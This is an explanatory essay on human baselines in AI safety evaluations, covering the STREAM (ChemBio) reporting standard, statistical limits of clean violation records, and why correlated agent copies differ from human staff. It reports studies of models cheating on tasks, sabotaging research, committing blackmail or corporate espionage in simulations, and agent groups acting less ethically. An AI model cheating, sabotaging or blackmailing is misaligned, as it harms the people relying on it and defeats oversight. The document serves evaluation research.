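*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for this kind of detail about every human baseline in a developer's report on a biological or chemical test. The developer has to state the basic facts about participants and how much time they had. For full credit, it also has to report how long they spent on a typical question and how it motivated them. It should disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group. These details must appear in the model report even if another organisation measured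 the baseline, so that outside readers can find all the evidence in one place.

Developers must also disclose differences between the test people took and the test the model took. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed a laboratory-protocol benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Human scores from the multiple-choice version would probably be too high a baseline, because people could guess from a list of answers. Using those scores would make the model look less capable than it is.

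The standard includes an invented example of good reporting. Fifteen biologists with doctorates and 4 to 28 years of experience take a test, with a limit of eight hours each. They can use the internet and molecular-modelling software but no AI assistants. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score, so basic pay for the group would total $24,000 if everyone used the full eight hours. They average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%.

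A model that scored 68% on this test would be at 110% of the expert level. Given the uncertainty in the experts' average, the true figure could be from 94% to 132%. The result also depends on which experts are chosen. The microbiologists in the example average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, their own speciality, but 58.3% on questions about delivering them.

The standard suggests that developers will usually want to report a model's best score as well as its average, because a single dangerous answer can do harm. In another of its invented examples, a model averages 47.3% and scores 68.8% in its best run. Against experts who average 62%, those scores would be 76% and 111% of the expert level. The higher figure gives the model an advantage, since each expert took the test only once. It could still be the right figure for assessing risk if a malicious user could run the model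 many times and recognise the best answer. A novice who could not tell good answers from bad ones would gain less from repeated runs.

Expert level may also be the wrong threshold, because a model well below it could still be dangerous if it gave novices knowledge they would otherwise lack. A third invented example in the standard therefore compares the model with novices, defined as people with an undergraduate science degree, who score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of danger and means more testing is needed.

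Developers sometimes have good reasons to omit a human baseline. Export-control law may restrict who can see the questions, or earlier models may already have far outscored the experts. In such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain the omission and provide another reference point, such as a score that a panel of specialists considers alarming. It warns against relying on comparisons with earlier models, because each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the absolute danger keeps rising.

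The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full credit for honestly describing a test of five unmotivated students, and readers would have to decide how much weight to give it.

### The same mistake can exaggerate danger or hide it

When human participants don't try hard on a test of ability, their scores fall and a dangerous model looks more capable than it is. One remedy is to pay participants for results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares models with human persuaders who earned money whenever a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, even if that answer was wrong.

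On a test of conduct, careless participants have the opposite effect. Suppose attentive people break a certain rule 3% of the time, but a fifth of the participants choose at random between complying, deviating and escalating. The measured human rate is then

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 33.3% ≈ 9%

An agent that breaks the rule 6% of the time appears to do better than people, although it breaks the rule twice as often as attentive people do. The table compares this with an invented test of expert ability:

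| | Attentive people | Careless sample | Agent | Agent relative to attentive people | Agent relative to careless sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 80% | 60% | 66% | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Rule broken | 3% | 9% | 6% | 2.0 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the careless sample could lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. In the second, the developer could release an agent that breaks rules more often than attentive staff would. The first mistake is usually easier to correct, but it does harm if it blocks useful research or draws attention away from more dangerous models.

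Unusually strong baselines cause the opposite of both errors. A baseline drawn from the best of several experts, like the one in TasteVal, could hide that a model already outperforms most specialists. A baseline of exceptionally scrupulous people would make an agent's ordinary conduct look bad.

Errors by the judge can also distort results, especially when violations are rare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test for deliberate sabotage of research in which a language model acting as judge flagged a small share of interactions. Human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm, usually because the tested model had made a reasonable but imperfect choice. Any human baseline would need the same review, as with the failed attempts in DeepMind's simulated house. Reviewing only flagged cases also cannot reveal sabotage that the judge missed.

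### What a clean record can show

A developer may report that an agent committed no violations at all. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the *rule of three*, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. An agent with no violations in 300 trials could still have a violation rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would commit about 100 violations in 10,000 tasks. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a violation.

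Two Claude models never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study. They made 240 attempts between them, which puts an upper limit of 1.25% on their combined cheating rate. Each model made only 120 attempts, so the limit for either one alone is 2.5%.

Those limits assume independent attempts, but each model repeated the same 20 tasks under six conditions. If a model always behaves the same way on a given task, it has effectively had only 20 trials, and the upper limit is about 14%. The appropriate upper limit is probably between 2.5% and 14%, because changing the conditions altered how often some other models cheated. Repeating the tests also cannot show how an agent would behave in situations they leave out.

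A record of no violations also doesn't show that an agent breaks rules less often than people do. If people break a rule 0.5% of the time, an agent with no violations in 300 trials could still break it twice as often. Measuring such a low human rate accurately would also take thousands of observations.

### One employee or a thousand copies

A precise human baseline does not settle whether typical human conduct is good enough for an agent. The argument in favour is that an agent that replaces people leaves nobody worse off if it breaks rules as often as they did and its violations are equally serious. On this view, insisting on perfection could keep people in the job who behave worse than the agent. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes having models play the same economic games as human participants and comparing their behaviour with the human range. Regulators could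 then use one method for all uses instead of inventing a standard for each.

Ordinary people also seem to judge humans and models by similar standards in some settings. In the two money-sharing games studied in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants considered an even split the most appropriate choice whether or not a language model was involved.

The main argument against such comparisons is that copies of one agent can all fail together. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks who face the same temptation, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving in. On average ten will, and the chance that more than 20 will is below 0.2%. If the clerks are replaced by 1,000 copies of an agent that has the same 1% chance, and the copies all act identically, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy breaks the rule and a 1% chance that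 all 1,000 do.

If each violation costs a fixed amount, the company should be indifferent between the two. But if a bank can absorb 20 improper payments and would collapse after 1,000, the copies are far more dangerous at the same average rate. Having one employee check another's work is also less useful when both are copies. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 1%, but if they always miss the same ones, they will still miss 10%.

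Models seem to vary less than people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected ten people's choices in each of more than 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to press a sister who has lost her job to repay a loan. They also asked 25 models for advice 20 times per dilemma. Where people split almost evenly, the models mostly gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. The study shows that repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a varied group of people, but the dilemmas are matters of opinion, and the study doesn't measure whether copies of a model break rules together.

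Correlation also makes faults easier to correct. A developer that finds a fault in one copy can fix them all, as Ozer and Nti did for the programming tasks by adding a sentence, whereas retraining 1,000 clerks is slow and uncertain. A company could also reduce the correlation by using several different models, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often lean in different directions on divisive questions. Human employees are not independent either, because they share managers and incentives. GAIN's workers broke rules three times as often when a superior or colleague encouraged it.

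The number of tasks matters even if failures are independent. Köbis and colleagues point out that people will delegate more often when agents are cheap and accessible, which increases total unethical behaviour. If an agent cheats at the human rate but people give it ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as much cheating.

Typical human conduct is therefore a reasonable target for minor violations whose harms simply add up, provided the volume of work stays about the same, but a poor target for rare, severe acts. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulations that test whether models will commit blackmail or corporate espionage. In *From 8B to frontier*, which extends such tests to 22 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among five models that misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs under every condition. An employer would hardly accept an agent that blackmailed people 1% of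 the time, even if 1% of employees would do the same in that position.

A rate measured on one agent may also not predict how several will behave together. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), human raters scored how ethical 74 proposals were, without knowing whether a single agent or a group had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the groups' averaged 0.38.
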